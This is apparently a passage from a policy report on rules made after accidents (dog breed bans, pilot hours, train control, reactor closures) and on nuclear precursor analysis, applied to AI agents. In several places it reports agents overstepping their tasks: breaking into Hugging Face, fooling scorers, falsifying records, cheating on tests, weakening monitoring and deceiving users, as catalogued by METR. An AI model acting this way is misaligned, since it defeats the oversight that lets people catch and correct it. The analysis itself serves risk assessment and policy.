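Knowing the physical cause of an accident was not enough to make a rule work. The Franklin Institute finished its experiments on boiler explosions two years before the 1838 steamboat act, which still failed. At Three Mile Island, the stuck valve was only a small part of the explanation, and the reforms dealt mostly with training and management. The double hull, the Therac-25's hardware circuit and the safety testing in the 1938 drug law do not depend on a full diagnosis. A double hull, for example, can limit a spill whatever made the ship hit the rock.

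All three cases have an outcome that could be counted, but this may only explain why they are known as successes. The legislators of 1852 had newspaper reports of deaths but no figures for the distance people travelled, which historians first estimated in the 1970s. Measurement probably helps people correct a rule more than it helps them write a good one at the start. The tanker committee complained that the Coast Guard's spill records were hard to obtain and varied in quality from year to year.

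Later revision may better explain why these rules reduced harm. Congress replaced the first steamboat act, the NRC became stricter during the 1980s, and shipping regulators worked on the flaws in early double hulls. These cases count against Romano's view that laws made in a crisis are very hard to revise, though only the steamboat correction required a new act of Congress. That correction took 14 years, during which more than 1,500 people died in explosions on the western rivers.

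Making owners pay for accidents had mixed results. The threat of lawsuits did little to change the behaviour of steamboat owners with few assets, but it seems to have had a real effect on oil companies, some of which left the tanker business largely to avoid the risk. Liability works best against companies that can afford to pay damages and expect to have to.

Inspection has the strongest support, but only when inspectors have a real test and the power to act on the result. The 1838 act and the NRC before Three Mile Island both provided for inspectors, but the NRC's inspectors relied heavily on the utilities' own records. Shortly before the accident, one of them completed an inspection without physically examining any equipment at the reactor that later melted. The 1852 inspectors had a pressure test with a clear pass mark, did not depend on fees from the boat owners and could order repairs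 at any time. INPO shows that inspectors paid by an industry can also be useful, at least when every company fears that an accident at one plant will turn the public against them all.

An inspectorate for AI agents would struggle to find an equivalent of the boiler pressure test. A boiler behaves the same whether or not an inspector is present, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face spent days trying to fool their scorer. Inspectors would need tests that agents could not recognise or manipulate, or would have to focus on things that do not depend on the agent's behaviour, such as whether the sandbox is secure and whether the staff on call know when to stop a run.

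## Rules after accidents that missed the cause or created new harm

Rules made after accidents can also do badly, for different reasons. Britain banned types of dog that caused few of the country's bites. The United States required new co-pilots to log more flying hours after a crash in which both pilots already had plenty of hours. American railroads had to spend billions on a system that prevents the kind of accident that prompted it but saves few lives. Closing nuclear reactors after Fukushima probably led to extra deaths from cold and air pollution.

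### Banned dog breeds

On 18 May 1991 a pit bull terrier mauled a six-year-old girl in Britain. After a public outcry, the House of Commons passed a bill in one day. The resulting Dangerous Dogs Act led to a ban on four types of dog: the pit bull terrier, the Japanese Tosa, the Dogo Argentino and the Fila Brasileiro. Owning one without a certificate of exemption became a crime.

A policy statement from Britain's veterinary associations, BVA (2023), cites a hospital study by Klaassen, Buckley and Esmail (1996), which found no significant fall in bites after the Act. The researchers recorded 134 consecutive bites by any mammal at one urban emergency department before the Act took effect, and another 134 two years later. Bites made up 1.2% of all visits in the first period and 1.23% in the second, and dogs inflicted about 74% and 73% of them. Humans bit about as many patients as the dog breed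 responsible for the most bites. The breeds considered dangerous caused only a small share of the injuries, so even a ban that worked perfectly would hardly have changed the total.

The study is too small to show whether the law reduced dog bites. It covered a few months at one hospital, with about 100 bites in each period and no comparison area, so it could easily have missed a fall of a fifth. It also reveals little about the deaths and severe maulings that prompted the law, because these are too rare to measure at one hospital.

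Studies from other countries disagree about whether breed restrictions reduce dog bite injuries. Wyker and Gupta (2024), in *Emergency department visits for dog bite injuries in Missouri municipalities*, matched towns with breed restrictions to towns without them that had similar populations, housing and estimated numbers of dogs. They found no association between the restrictions and emergency visits for bites from 2010 to 2015. Both work for the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. A 2013 study by Malathi Raghavan and colleagues found that hospital admissions for dog bites in Manitoba, Canada, were about 18% lower after local pit bull bans than before them. A ban may therefore prevent some serious injuries, but nobody has shown that the British one did.

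BVA notes that hospital admissions for dog bites in England have risen steadily since the 1990s. The figures do not prove that the ban failed, because they cover all breeds and the number of dogs has also changed. A better sign of a problem with the ban is that owners could turn to powerful dogs that were not on the list. *The Use of Structured Professional Judgement*, a paper on assessing the risk of bites, describes how a sharp rise in deaths in 2023 led the government to add a fifth type, the American Bully XL. A rule that restricted AI models by name would have the same weakness, since a developer could release a similar model under another name.

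The Act also places an unusual burden on owners, who must prove that their dog is not a banned type. Parliament corrected some of the Act's faults in 1997, when it gave courts more discretion over whether to have a banned dog killed, and in 2014, when it extended the offence of letting a dog of any breed get dangerously out of control to private property. Neither amendment removed the list of banned types, and *Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2025) still asked whether the Act was workable.

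### The 1,500-hour rule

On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, and crashed into a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. When the aircraft's systems warned of an approaching stall, the captain pulled back on the controls, which made the stall worse. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, named this response the probable cause. The crew had also failed to watch their speed, and the captain had a history of failed flight tests.

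After the Colgan Air crash, Congress passed a law in 2010 requiring airline co-pilots to hold the same certificate as captains, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Co-pilots could previously start with about 250 hours. The rule took effect in 2013, with lower thresholds for former military pilots and graduates of approved aviation courses. But both pilots in the crash already had more than 1,500 hours; the captain had 3,379 and the co-pilot had 2,244.

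Defenders of the rule can point out that the captain had only about 600 hours when Colgan hired him in 2005, so the rule would have delayed his start. But by 2009 he had flown well over 2,000 more hours and still reacted wrongly to a stall warning. Practice at recovering from stalls, or a closer look at his failed tests, would have addressed the problem more directly.

The best evidence on whether extra flight hours make better recruits comes from the Pilot Source Study, a series of papers by American aviation academics who compared airlines' training records. The first paper covered 2,156 pilots whom regional airlines hired between 2005 and 2009. Those who arrived with 500 to 1,000 hours tended to do best. A later paper found that pilots hired after the rule took effect needed more extra training and were less likely to complete it.

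These results don't show that flying more hours makes pilots worse, since airlines may have been accepting weaker applicants because fewer people qualified. Performance in training is also only a rough guide to safety, and many of the researchers worked at universities that train pilots, which benefit if graduates can reach an airline sooner. Still, the results don't support treating 1,500 hours as an important threshold. When the FAA assessed its rule in 2013, it could not find a measurable relationship between the 1,500-hour requirement and accidents.

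The rule's effect on the supply of pilots is easier to see but hard to measure. In 2014 GAO reported that 11 of the 12 regional airlines it interviewed were missing their hiring targets. But pilots' earnings had fallen since 2000, and a shortage would normally raise them. Low starting pay at regional airlines may have deterred as many people as the rule did.

The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, and relatives of the Colgan victims defend the rule by pointing to the safety record since the crash. Between the crash and January 2025, accidents on American passenger airlines killed only two passengers, one in 2018 and one in 2019. The January 2025 collision near Washington, which killed 67 people, involved an army helicopter and was unrelated to co-pilots' hours. But the safety record they cite began more than four years before the rule took effect. The 2010 law also led to new rules on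 fatigue and stall training, which are at least as likely to have helped.

One of the law's better-aimed provisions, and the last to be carried out, required the FAA to create a database so that airlines could check applicants' training records. The FAA did not issue the final rule until 2021. In February 2019, an Atlas Air cargo jet crashed in Texas, killing all three people on board, after its co-pilot reacted wrongly to an accidental change of flight mode. He had about 5,000 flight hours and had concealed training failures at earlier employers. The NTSB listed the database's delay among the contributing causes. Congress left the 1,500-hour requirement unchanged when it renewed the FAA's powers in 2024.

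### Automatic train control

Congress had a much better understanding of the cause after the collision at Chatsworth, California, on 12 September 2008. A commuter train ran past a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people and injuring more than 100. Investigators believe the driver missed the signal because he was texting. Thirty-four days after the collision, President Bush signed a law requiring railroads to install positive train control on lines that carry passengers or certain poisonous materials. The system sends speed limits and permission to proceed to equipment on the train, which applies the brakes if the driver ignores them.

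Positive train control would have prevented the Chatsworth crash. The NTSB had been asking for automatic controls since 1970, and a bill to require them was already before Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*.

The difficulty was the system's price, which the rail regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), expected to be about twenty times the value of its safety benefits. GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (2010) gives the FRA's estimates over 20 years. The totals depend on the discount rate, which is how much less a dollar counts for each year before it is spent or saved. At a rate of 3%, the FRA expected costs of $13.2 billion and safety benefits of $674 million. At 7%, it expected costs of $9.5 billion and benefits of $440 million.

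*Preventing a Regulatory Train Wreck* (Ellig and Horney, 2016) explains how the FRA estimated the benefits of train control at about $65 million a year. The agency put a dollar value on the deaths, injuries and damage from past accidents that train control could have prevented, including several notorious crashes missing from its database. It then allowed for precautions that railroads had already taken and assumed the new system would prevent 80% of the remaining accidents.

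The benefits of train control are small because the accidents it prevents are rare. In the ten years to February 2016, 7,695 people died on American railroads. Of these, 95% were trespassers or were involved in accidents at level crossings, and train control addresses neither problem. Only 75 were passengers, and not all of those died in crashes. The FRA had earlier estimated that train control could have prevented an average of seven deaths a year between 1987 and 1997. It expected upkeep alone to cost $850 million a year, or about $120 million for each of those deaths. At the time, the Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at roughly $6 million.

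GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013) agreed that costs exceeded benefits but had little confidence in the exact figures, partly because some of the data were up to ten years old. The largest dispute was over benefits other than safety. Resor, Smith and Patel's earlier paper, *Positive Train Control*, put the total benefits of a nationwide system at $2.2 billion to $3.8 billion a year, against a one-off cost of at most $4.4 billion. The FRA also calculated that savings on fuel, better use of track and freight moving from lorries to trains could eventually cover the costs, but it left those gains out of its main estimate because they were too uncertain. Most railroads then added a simpler version to their existing signals, and GAO thought this version was unlikely to produce such gains without further investment.

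Defenders can also argue that averages understate the danger. NTSB (2021) counts 154 accidents between 1969 and 2019 that train control could have prevented. One was the 2005 accident at Graniteville, South Carolina, where chlorine from a ruptured tank car killed nine people. A similar leak in a city could kill many more. This argument is serious, and it also applies to catastrophic risk from AI. But to close the gap between its costs and benefits, the train control system would have to prevent the equivalent of more than 100 extra deaths every year at the department's valuation.

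The FRA had published a study in 2004 that found the costs far above the safety benefits, and congressional committees held six hearings on rail safety after that, so haste does not explain why Congress went ahead. Ellig and Horney found that only one witness mentioned the study. They work in a free-market research tradition that is sceptical of regulation, but how rarely the study came up is a matter of record. The FRA wrote in the Federal Register (2010) that the law was a policy decision to require the system "despite the implementation costs".

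The law also set a deadline of the end of 2015, which was too early for the technology. Railroads had to develop more than 20 major components and make their systems work on one another's tracks. By the end of 2012, they had fully equipped less than 1% of the locomotives that needed the technology. Congress moved the deadline to 2018 and allowed extensions to 2020 for railroads that met certain conditions.

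People died in preventable crashes in the meantime. In May 2015, an Amtrak train took a curve in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit, killing eight passengers. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that the system was running on all 57,536 required route miles. Railroads had spent 12 years and roughly $15 billion on it, according to Carrier Management (2023).

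After the railroads sued, the FRA eased the burden in 2012 by changing its rule so that about 10,000 miles of low-risk track could escape the requirement. At the 7% rate, it expected the change to save $620 million and give up less than $27 million in safety benefits. GAO's *Positive Train Control Costs* found that running the system took only a small part of most commuter agencies' operating budgets in 2022, though the agencies expected the cost to grow. *Greener Rail Safety Opportunities for Progress* credits train control with helping to reduce the worst kinds of accident since 2020, but does not separate its effect from that of other improvements. Train control probably does save lives, but the same money might have saved far more at level crossings, and Congress never compared the two.

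### Trading one risk for another

In 1998 the FRA also warned that if the cost of train control forced commuter railroads to cut services, some passengers would switch to less safe ways of travelling, such as driving. In their 1995 book *Risk versus Risk*, John Graham and Jonathan Wiener called this kind of effect a risk trade-off, in which a measure against one danger increases another, sometimes for different people.

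The FAA once declined to make a safety rule after an accident because it expected the rule to create new harm. In 1989, an infant on a parent's lap died in a crash at Sioux City, Iowa, and the NTSB called for small children to have their own restraints. Parents would then have had to buy an extra ticket, and the FAA expected some families to drive instead, which is much more dangerous per mile.

The harm a rule creates is easy to overlook because, unlike the accident, it usually has no identifiable victims. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) notes that plane and train crashes cause more emotion in France than road accidents, which kill over 3,000 people there each year. Deaths from air pollution are even harder to notice because death certificates don't name the power station.

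### Japan's idle reactors

The tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Over the next 14 months every other reactor in the country stopped, mostly because operators shut them for routine inspections and did not get permission to restart. Apart from two that ran for a little over a year, none restarted until August 2015. Utilities burned imported fossil fuel instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions.

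Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2019) estimated how this affected people's health. Regions had relied on nuclear power to different degrees, so electricity prices rose by different amounts. The researchers used those differences to estimate how much the higher prices reduced electricity use, and then how much deaths in very cold weather rose as people heated their homes less. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in the 21 largest cities, which hold 28% of the population.

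The calculation depends on people having used less electricity because of prices. But the government was also urging everyone to save power, and some households would have done so at any price. A later study by Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that these campaigns raised deaths, especially on very hot days, when people left their air conditioning off. That makes the estimate based on prices less certain but strengthens the case that the shutdown was dangerous, because the campaigns were a response to the loss of the reactors. Neidell and colleagues also left out deaths from the smoke produced by burning more fossil fuel.

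Japanese authorities have attributed one death to radiation from the Fukushima accident. They have linked more than 2,000 other deaths in the prefecture to the hardships that followed the disaster, many of them among elderly evacuees. Closing the other reactors could not have prevented any of those deaths. It lowered the chance of a second accident, but nobody in 2011 could reliably estimate by how much. A halt of some months to check flood defences and backup power was therefore defensible. The case for the halt weakened as it stretched into years and the harm from doing without the power accumulated.

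### Germany's phase-out

Germany had no comparable tsunami risk, but Fukushima revived a long dispute over nuclear power there. An earlier government had planned to close all the reactors by about 2022, and Angela Merkel's government had since extended their lives into the 2030s. Days after the accident, as an estimated 250,000 people protested, Merkel's government suspended the extension and took older reactors offline. Eight of the country's 17 reactors never reopened, and the rest closed in stages, the last three in April 2023.

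Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the cost of the first ten closures. They built a statistical model that used hourly data on demand, weather, fuel prices and power plant characteristics to predict how much each plant would have produced with and without the closures. The difference indicated that mainly coal plants, along with plants abroad that exported electricity to Germany, had made up for the lost nuclear power.

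The researchers then estimated how much more pollution people near those plants had breathed and used health research to estimate how many deaths this would cause. They assigned a monetary value to the deaths and added higher operating costs and carbon emissions. The total was about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from deaths due to air pollution. World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*, from an industry association's news service, reports the toll as 1,100 extra deaths a year.

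The effect of the phase-out on coal use, like the change in road deaths in Connecticut, should be compared with what would have happened otherwise. Defenders of the phase-out often reply that Germany did not burn more coal, and the study's data support this. Coal plants produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, while net electricity exports rose from 3.5 to 33.5 terawatt-hours. But wind and solar power were growing quickly, and that growth could have displaced coal if the reactors had kept running.

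That comparison is also the part of the estimate most open to challenge. The model starts from the demand left over after wind and solar, so it assumes the closures did not affect their growth. If closing the reactors encouraged Germany to build renewables faster, the true cost was lower. The estimated number of deaths also depends on health studies, and the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, argues that many such studies cannot properly account for diseases that take years to develop. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a 2025 preprint that also used hourly data, likewise found that the closures led to avoidable carbon emissions.

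In the published version of the study, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) give a lower and wider range for the cost, €3 billion to €8 billion a year. They still conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

A rough calculation suggests that the reactor closures cost more than they were worth. If a major accident would cost €500 billion, closing ten reactors at a cost of €3 billion a year would have to prevent one such accident about every 170 years to be justified. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for a combined 14,500 years or so, with two accidents on that scale, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one about every 700 years. The closures could still be worthwhile if an accident would cost several times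 as much, or if these reactors were unusually dangerous, but there is little evidence for either.

In a 2015 survey, more than 81% of Germans nevertheless supported the nuclear phase-out. People may reasonably accept large sacrifices to avoid a disaster that would make a region uninhabitable, but probably few of them knew that these sacrifices included deaths.

### The five tests applied

Rules for AI agents could produce a similar trade-off. If they made closely monitored agents slow or expensive to use, some people would switch to open models that nobody monitors. Regulators could watch for this only if they counted use and incidents for both the monitored agents and the open models.

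The table applies the five tests from the Connecticut case. The dog ban and the pilot rule did worst on the first test, and train control did worst on the third. The reactor closures seem to have failed the most important test, which is whether harm fell overall.

| Test | Dog breeds | 1,500 hours | Train control | Reactor closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it address the cause? | Barely: the listed types caused few bites | Barely: both pilots had more hours | Yes | In part in Japan, hardly in Germany |
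| Did harm fall? | No fall detected | Good record, but it began before the rule | Probably, by a few deaths a year | Probably rose |
| What was the burden? | Owners must prove their dog is legal | A longer route to an airline job | About $15 billion to install | Dearer electricity |
| Did it create new risks? | Owners could switch to unlisted types | None clearly shown | Possibly more travel by road | Deaths from cold, heat and pollution |
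| Did anyone correct it? | In part, in 1997 and 2014 | Congress left it in place in 2024 | In part: fewer miles, later deadlines | Japan has restarted some reactors, Germany none |

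## What small incidents reveal about catastrophic risk

AI agents have mostly done limited harm so far: they have lost files, deleted databases and, at worst, broken into Hugging Face, which recovered. Lawmakers who worry about catastrophic risk therefore have to judge how much they can learn about large failures from small ones. Safety engineers have argued about the same question for almost a century.

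### Heinrich's ratio

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers insurance company, published *Industrial Accident Prevention*. He estimated that in a group of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Many safety managers concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent disasters in the same proportion. Later researchers could not check the figures because they could not find his records.

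The conclusion also depends heavily on the word "similar". If workers keep slipping on the same oily floor, whether a slip causes a bruise or a fractured skull is largely luck, so cleaning the floor prevents both. But a factory's accident total mixes many kinds of event. Suppose a plant records 100 injuries a year, 95 from slips and cuts and five from leaks of flammable gas. Preventing 80 of the slips and cuts would reduce the total by 80% but leave the danger of an explosion unchanged.

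### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Relief valves opened, the liquid poured out of a vent stack, and the vapour cloud it formed caught fire and exploded. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

The refinery had looked safe by its injury rate, the measure that most companies watched. Safety+Health's *A ‘significant and disturbing trend’* quotes Bill Hoyle, a retired manager of investigations at the board, who said the site had "a very low injury rate" while its process safety programme was "in shambles". Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. The injury rate mostly reflects personal safety, which means preventing falls, cuts and similar injuries, because these are far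 more common.

At the board's urging, BP set up and paid for a review panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. Its members included Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25. The panel found "material deficiencies" in safety at all five of BP's American refineries, according to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*. It concluded that BP had made real progress in reducing personal injuries but had mistaken this for evidence that process safety was acceptable, as Izundu reported at the time. BP's funding is no reason to doubt this finding, because the finding was damaging to the company.

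The refinery had better warnings before the explosion. ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007) cites the board's count of 23 deaths there in the previous 30 years, along with many releases of hazardous material. Towers had overfilled before, and there had been several attempts since 1991 to remove vent systems of the kind that failed. The site itself had listed "Texas City kills someone" among its key risks for 2005.

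Small incidents such as releases and overfilled towers did reveal the danger of an explosion at Texas City, but minor injuries such as sprained ankles did not. BP could have had the same low injury rate whether or not its explosion hazards were under control. Some in the industry still relied on injury rates after the disaster. Safety+Health quotes an industry representative who defended refineries' safety record by citing their 2008 rate of 1.1 injuries per 100 workers, compared with 5 in manufacturing as a whole.

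### Scoring an event by what it could have caused

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, uses a method that avoids BP's mistake. Its analysts look for precursors, events that complete some of the steps leading to a catastrophe. They score each one by the probability that it would have damaged the reactor's core, regardless of the harm it actually caused. An expert committee recommended this kind of analysis in 1978, and the NRC set up a programme to do it after Three Mile Island.

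NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out two calculations. If something has already gone wrong, such as a loss of outside power, analysts take that as given and calculate the probability that enough other safeguards would also have failed. If a plant has merely been running with a broken or weakened part, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted:

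increase in risk = P(core damage with the fault) − P(core damage without it)

An event generally counts as a precursor if the resulting probability is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

Nuclear plants have to report a wide range of faults, so most of the events reported to the NRC are not precursors. In 2024 it received 165 reports, screened out 141, and found that nine of the remaining 24 were precursors. It identified a tenth precursor from an inspection.

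A plain count of precursors can mislead because a few of them may carry most of the risk. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A regulator that halved the number of precursors but missed those two would have left most of the risk in place.

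### The hole at Davis-Besse

In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio made a mistake similar to the later one at Three Mile Island. In February 2002, the plant's owner found cracks in several nozzles that pass through the reactor vessel's heavy steel lid. During the repair, one nozzle came loose, and workers discovered that leaking coolant, which contains boric acid, had eaten a cavity into the lid beside it. Over an area of about 16.5 square inches, roughly the size of two playing cards, only a thin stainless steel lining was holding in the reactor's high-pressure water. The nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

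The lining held and no radiation escaped. But inspectors then found that, in an accident, debris could have blocked the sump from which the emergency pumps would eventually have to draw water. It could also have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) considers the year before the discovery. In the most important sequence, the lid gives way and causes a large leak, emergency cooling starts correctly, and then debris blocks the sump. The analysts estimated a 3% chance of a large leak that year, compared with a normal figure of five in a million. They put the chance of a blocked sump after such a leak at 20%, and the chance that operators would fail to recover from the blockage at 80%. Multiplying these gives:

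0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048

That is about five chances in 1,000. Smaller leaks and other sequences brought the total to six in 1,000. If 167 plants had each run for a year in this condition, about one would probably have damaged its core.

The combination of faults mattered more than any one of them. Another NRC procedure, which scores each fault separately, had rated the sump and the pumps as much less serious than the lid. Scoring the faults together gave a much higher risk (NRC, 2004). NRC (2004) ranked only four events since 1979 above Davis-Besse, including Three Mile Island.

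The figure of six in 1,000 is a rough estimate. When the analysts varied their assumptions about the sump, preliminary results ranged from two to 30 in 1,000. Even the lowest figure would have made Davis-Besse a significant precursor, though an injury count for the same year would not have reflected the risk.

Nobody can yet score an agent incident this way. The NRC's analysts had a map of the routes to core damage, along with records or tests of how often pumps, valves and operators fail. AI researchers can describe some routes to catastrophe, but they have no measured failure rates for most of the safeguards along them. They can still ask what else would have had to go wrong for an incident to become a catastrophe. Almost everything else would have had to go wrong in the Replit deletion, and fewer things in the Hugging Face break-in, though people disagree about how many fewer.

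### How far one incident should change a belief

Without failure rates, a lawmaker can still reason about what an incident reveals. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis after a piece of evidence. Let *M* be the hypothesis that a dangerous mechanism exists, for example that a common way of training agents makes them willing to defeat human oversight. Let *E* be the incident. Then:

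P(*M* given *E*) = P(*E* given *M*) × P(*M*) ÷ [P(*E* given *M*) × P(*M*) + P(*E* given not *M*) × P(not *M*)]

Suppose a lawmaker is 10% confident that the mechanism exists. Then an incident occurs that was 80% likely if the mechanism exists and 40% likely if it does not, perhaps because ordinary bugs often cause such incidents. By Bayes' rule, the lawmaker's confidence should rise to (0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9), or about 18%.

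Now suppose ordinary bugs hardly ever cause such an incident, so it was only 5% likely without the mechanism. The bottom of the fraction becomes 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.125, and confidence should rise to 64%. Even if the harm is identical in both cases, confidence should rise further in this one because something harmless is less likely to explain the incident.

Investigating an accident can matter more than the accident's size. A deleted database is roughly what anyone would expect from a careless program with too much access, so it is weak evidence of anything worse. If the agent also altered the logs to hide the deletion, that would be much stronger evidence, even if the company restored everything within an hour.

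Several weak incidents can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent. Five independent incidents, each twice as likely with the mechanism as without it, would raise the lawmaker's probability estimate from 10% to 78%. Five reports of the same model making the same mistake in the same test would justify a much smaller increase.

A period with no reported incidents is also evidence, if somebody would have noticed an incident. In the second example, such a period should lower the lawmaker's confidence from 10% to about 2%, but it should hardly lower it if nobody is looking for incidents.

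### Near misses that reassure people

People often see a near miss as a success rather than a warning. In 2008 Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University published experiments in which participants judged the manager of an unmanned space mission. Some read that the mission had failed, some that it had succeeded, and some that it had succeeded only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one and much more highly than the unsuccessful one, although the lucky and unsuccessful managers had made the same decisions.

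In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to take the risk. They knew the stated odds of damage but worried about them less.

These choices were hypothetical, but Dillon and Tinsley, with Peter Madsen, later studied data on real American airlines from 1990 to 2007. They found that the airlines became safer after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses with no clear sign of danger. In experiments on hurricanes and flood insurance, people similarly became more cautious when the description of a near miss made clear how close the harm had come, and less cautious when it stressed that nothing had happened.

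Becoming less worried after a near miss can be reasonable if a well-designed safeguard stopped the accident, because the event is then evidence that the safeguard works. If luck stopped it, the event is evidence only of danger. Nobody knows why many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack suddenly stopped, so their stopping is weak evidence that OpenAI's safeguards work.

OpenAI's staff may have become complacent in the weeks before the attack. Earlier escapes had done no known damage, and staff let the tests continue after the June alert, though they may simply have misunderstood it. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) described how complacency and misunderstanding can combine when time passes without an accident, as staff forget what their safety systems were for and "people can forget to be afraid."

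### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the closest thing to a list of precursors for AI agents. It collects 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intentions. METR gathered them for a study of whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

METR rates each incident on two scales. One, called overreach, measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. The other measures how much it did to deceive people or avoid detection. Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest level covers agents that stayed within the task, and the highest covers agents that resisted an active investigation or a shutdown attempt.

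Like the NRC's scores, these ratings depend on how close an event came to something worse, not on the damage it did. But an AI model ranked the incidents within each level, and the ratings are ranks rather than probabilities, so nobody can add them up or use them to say that one incident was ten times as dangerous as another.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

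METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on these incidents and on access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged that agents at the time could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months. The falsified records in the Hugging Face attack were apparently only small tests, but they went beyond what METR had found in the logs of the earlier cases.

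The collection cannot show how often agents misbehave. METR took 18 incidents from its own tests, picking the most interesting after skimming more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models. That number probably has more to do with how much Anthropic publishes than with how badly its models behave. The last two came from companies that asked to remain anonymous.

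The companies also had some control over what METR could publish. Any company could have silently left the exercise before approving the release of its information. METR also held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor important. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or chose not to report.

Calculating how often agents misbehave requires a denominator, such as the number of sessions in which an agent could have misbehaved. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* provides one for programming agents. In one set of about 5,000 sessions, 1.9% contained a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission. In another set of about 3,700 sessions, the rate was 0.0%. The rates differ too much for either to represent agents in general, but researchers can investigate why they differ, which they could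 not do with only a list of incidents.

### What incident databases leave out

Public databases are much larger than METR's collection but less useful for judging catastrophic risk. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor had 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to harm. Both databases rely mainly on news reports.

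Before an event enters an incident database, someone has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved, make a record, and pass it to somebody who reports it. The people who run the database then have to find the report and judge that it fits their definition of an incident. They will probably include a chatbot that shocks an American user and goes viral, but miss a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises some districts of a country where few people speak English.

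Duplicates, however, inflate the totals. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed repeated entries and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

Growing use can also make a technology look more dangerous when it is becoming safer. Mengesha and colleagues used company figures and surveys to estimate that harmful chatbot responses in such conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the number of conversations roughly tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a harmful response fell from about 60% to 33%. These estimates extrapolate from OpenAI's data to every other chatbot and could easily be far off.

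For catastrophic risk, the most important gap is probably inside companies. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 cases from the AI Incident Database and found that outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers detected 95% of them, while the companies' own monitoring detected only 24. Companies may seldom notice their own failures, or they may fix the ones they notice without telling anyone, so those cases never reach the database.

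The Hugging Face case suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. The agents' message boards of May and June were among the most informative precursors so far, but the public learned about them only because a later attack reached another company. If OpenAI had repaired its package service properly in early July, there might be no public record of them.

### Catastrophes that agent incidents reveal little about

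AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways, and an incident is evidence only about those that share its mechanism. The break-in is close to proof that an AI system can attack real companies' servers with little human direction, so it is direct evidence of what criminals or hostile governments could do with a similar model. It is also good evidence that some agents will knowingly cross limits, at least in a setting like OpenAI's.

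The incident in which agents cheated on a hacking test reveals almost nothing about whether somebody could use AI to make a biological weapon. That depends on whether a person wants to do it, whether a model gives them help they could not easily get elsewhere, and whether they can obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. The agents would have been about equally likely to cheat whether the biological risk was high or low, so the incident should barely change a lawmaker's estimate of that risk.

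Better evidence would come from tests of how much a model helps people with laboratory tasks, records of users trying to get past its safeguards, and suspicious orders for synthetic DNA. Incident reports will seldom contain such evidence. Mengesha and colleagues note that attackers do not disclose what they are doing and that failed attacks go unreported. Their method could not establish a trend even for AI-assisted cyberattacks.

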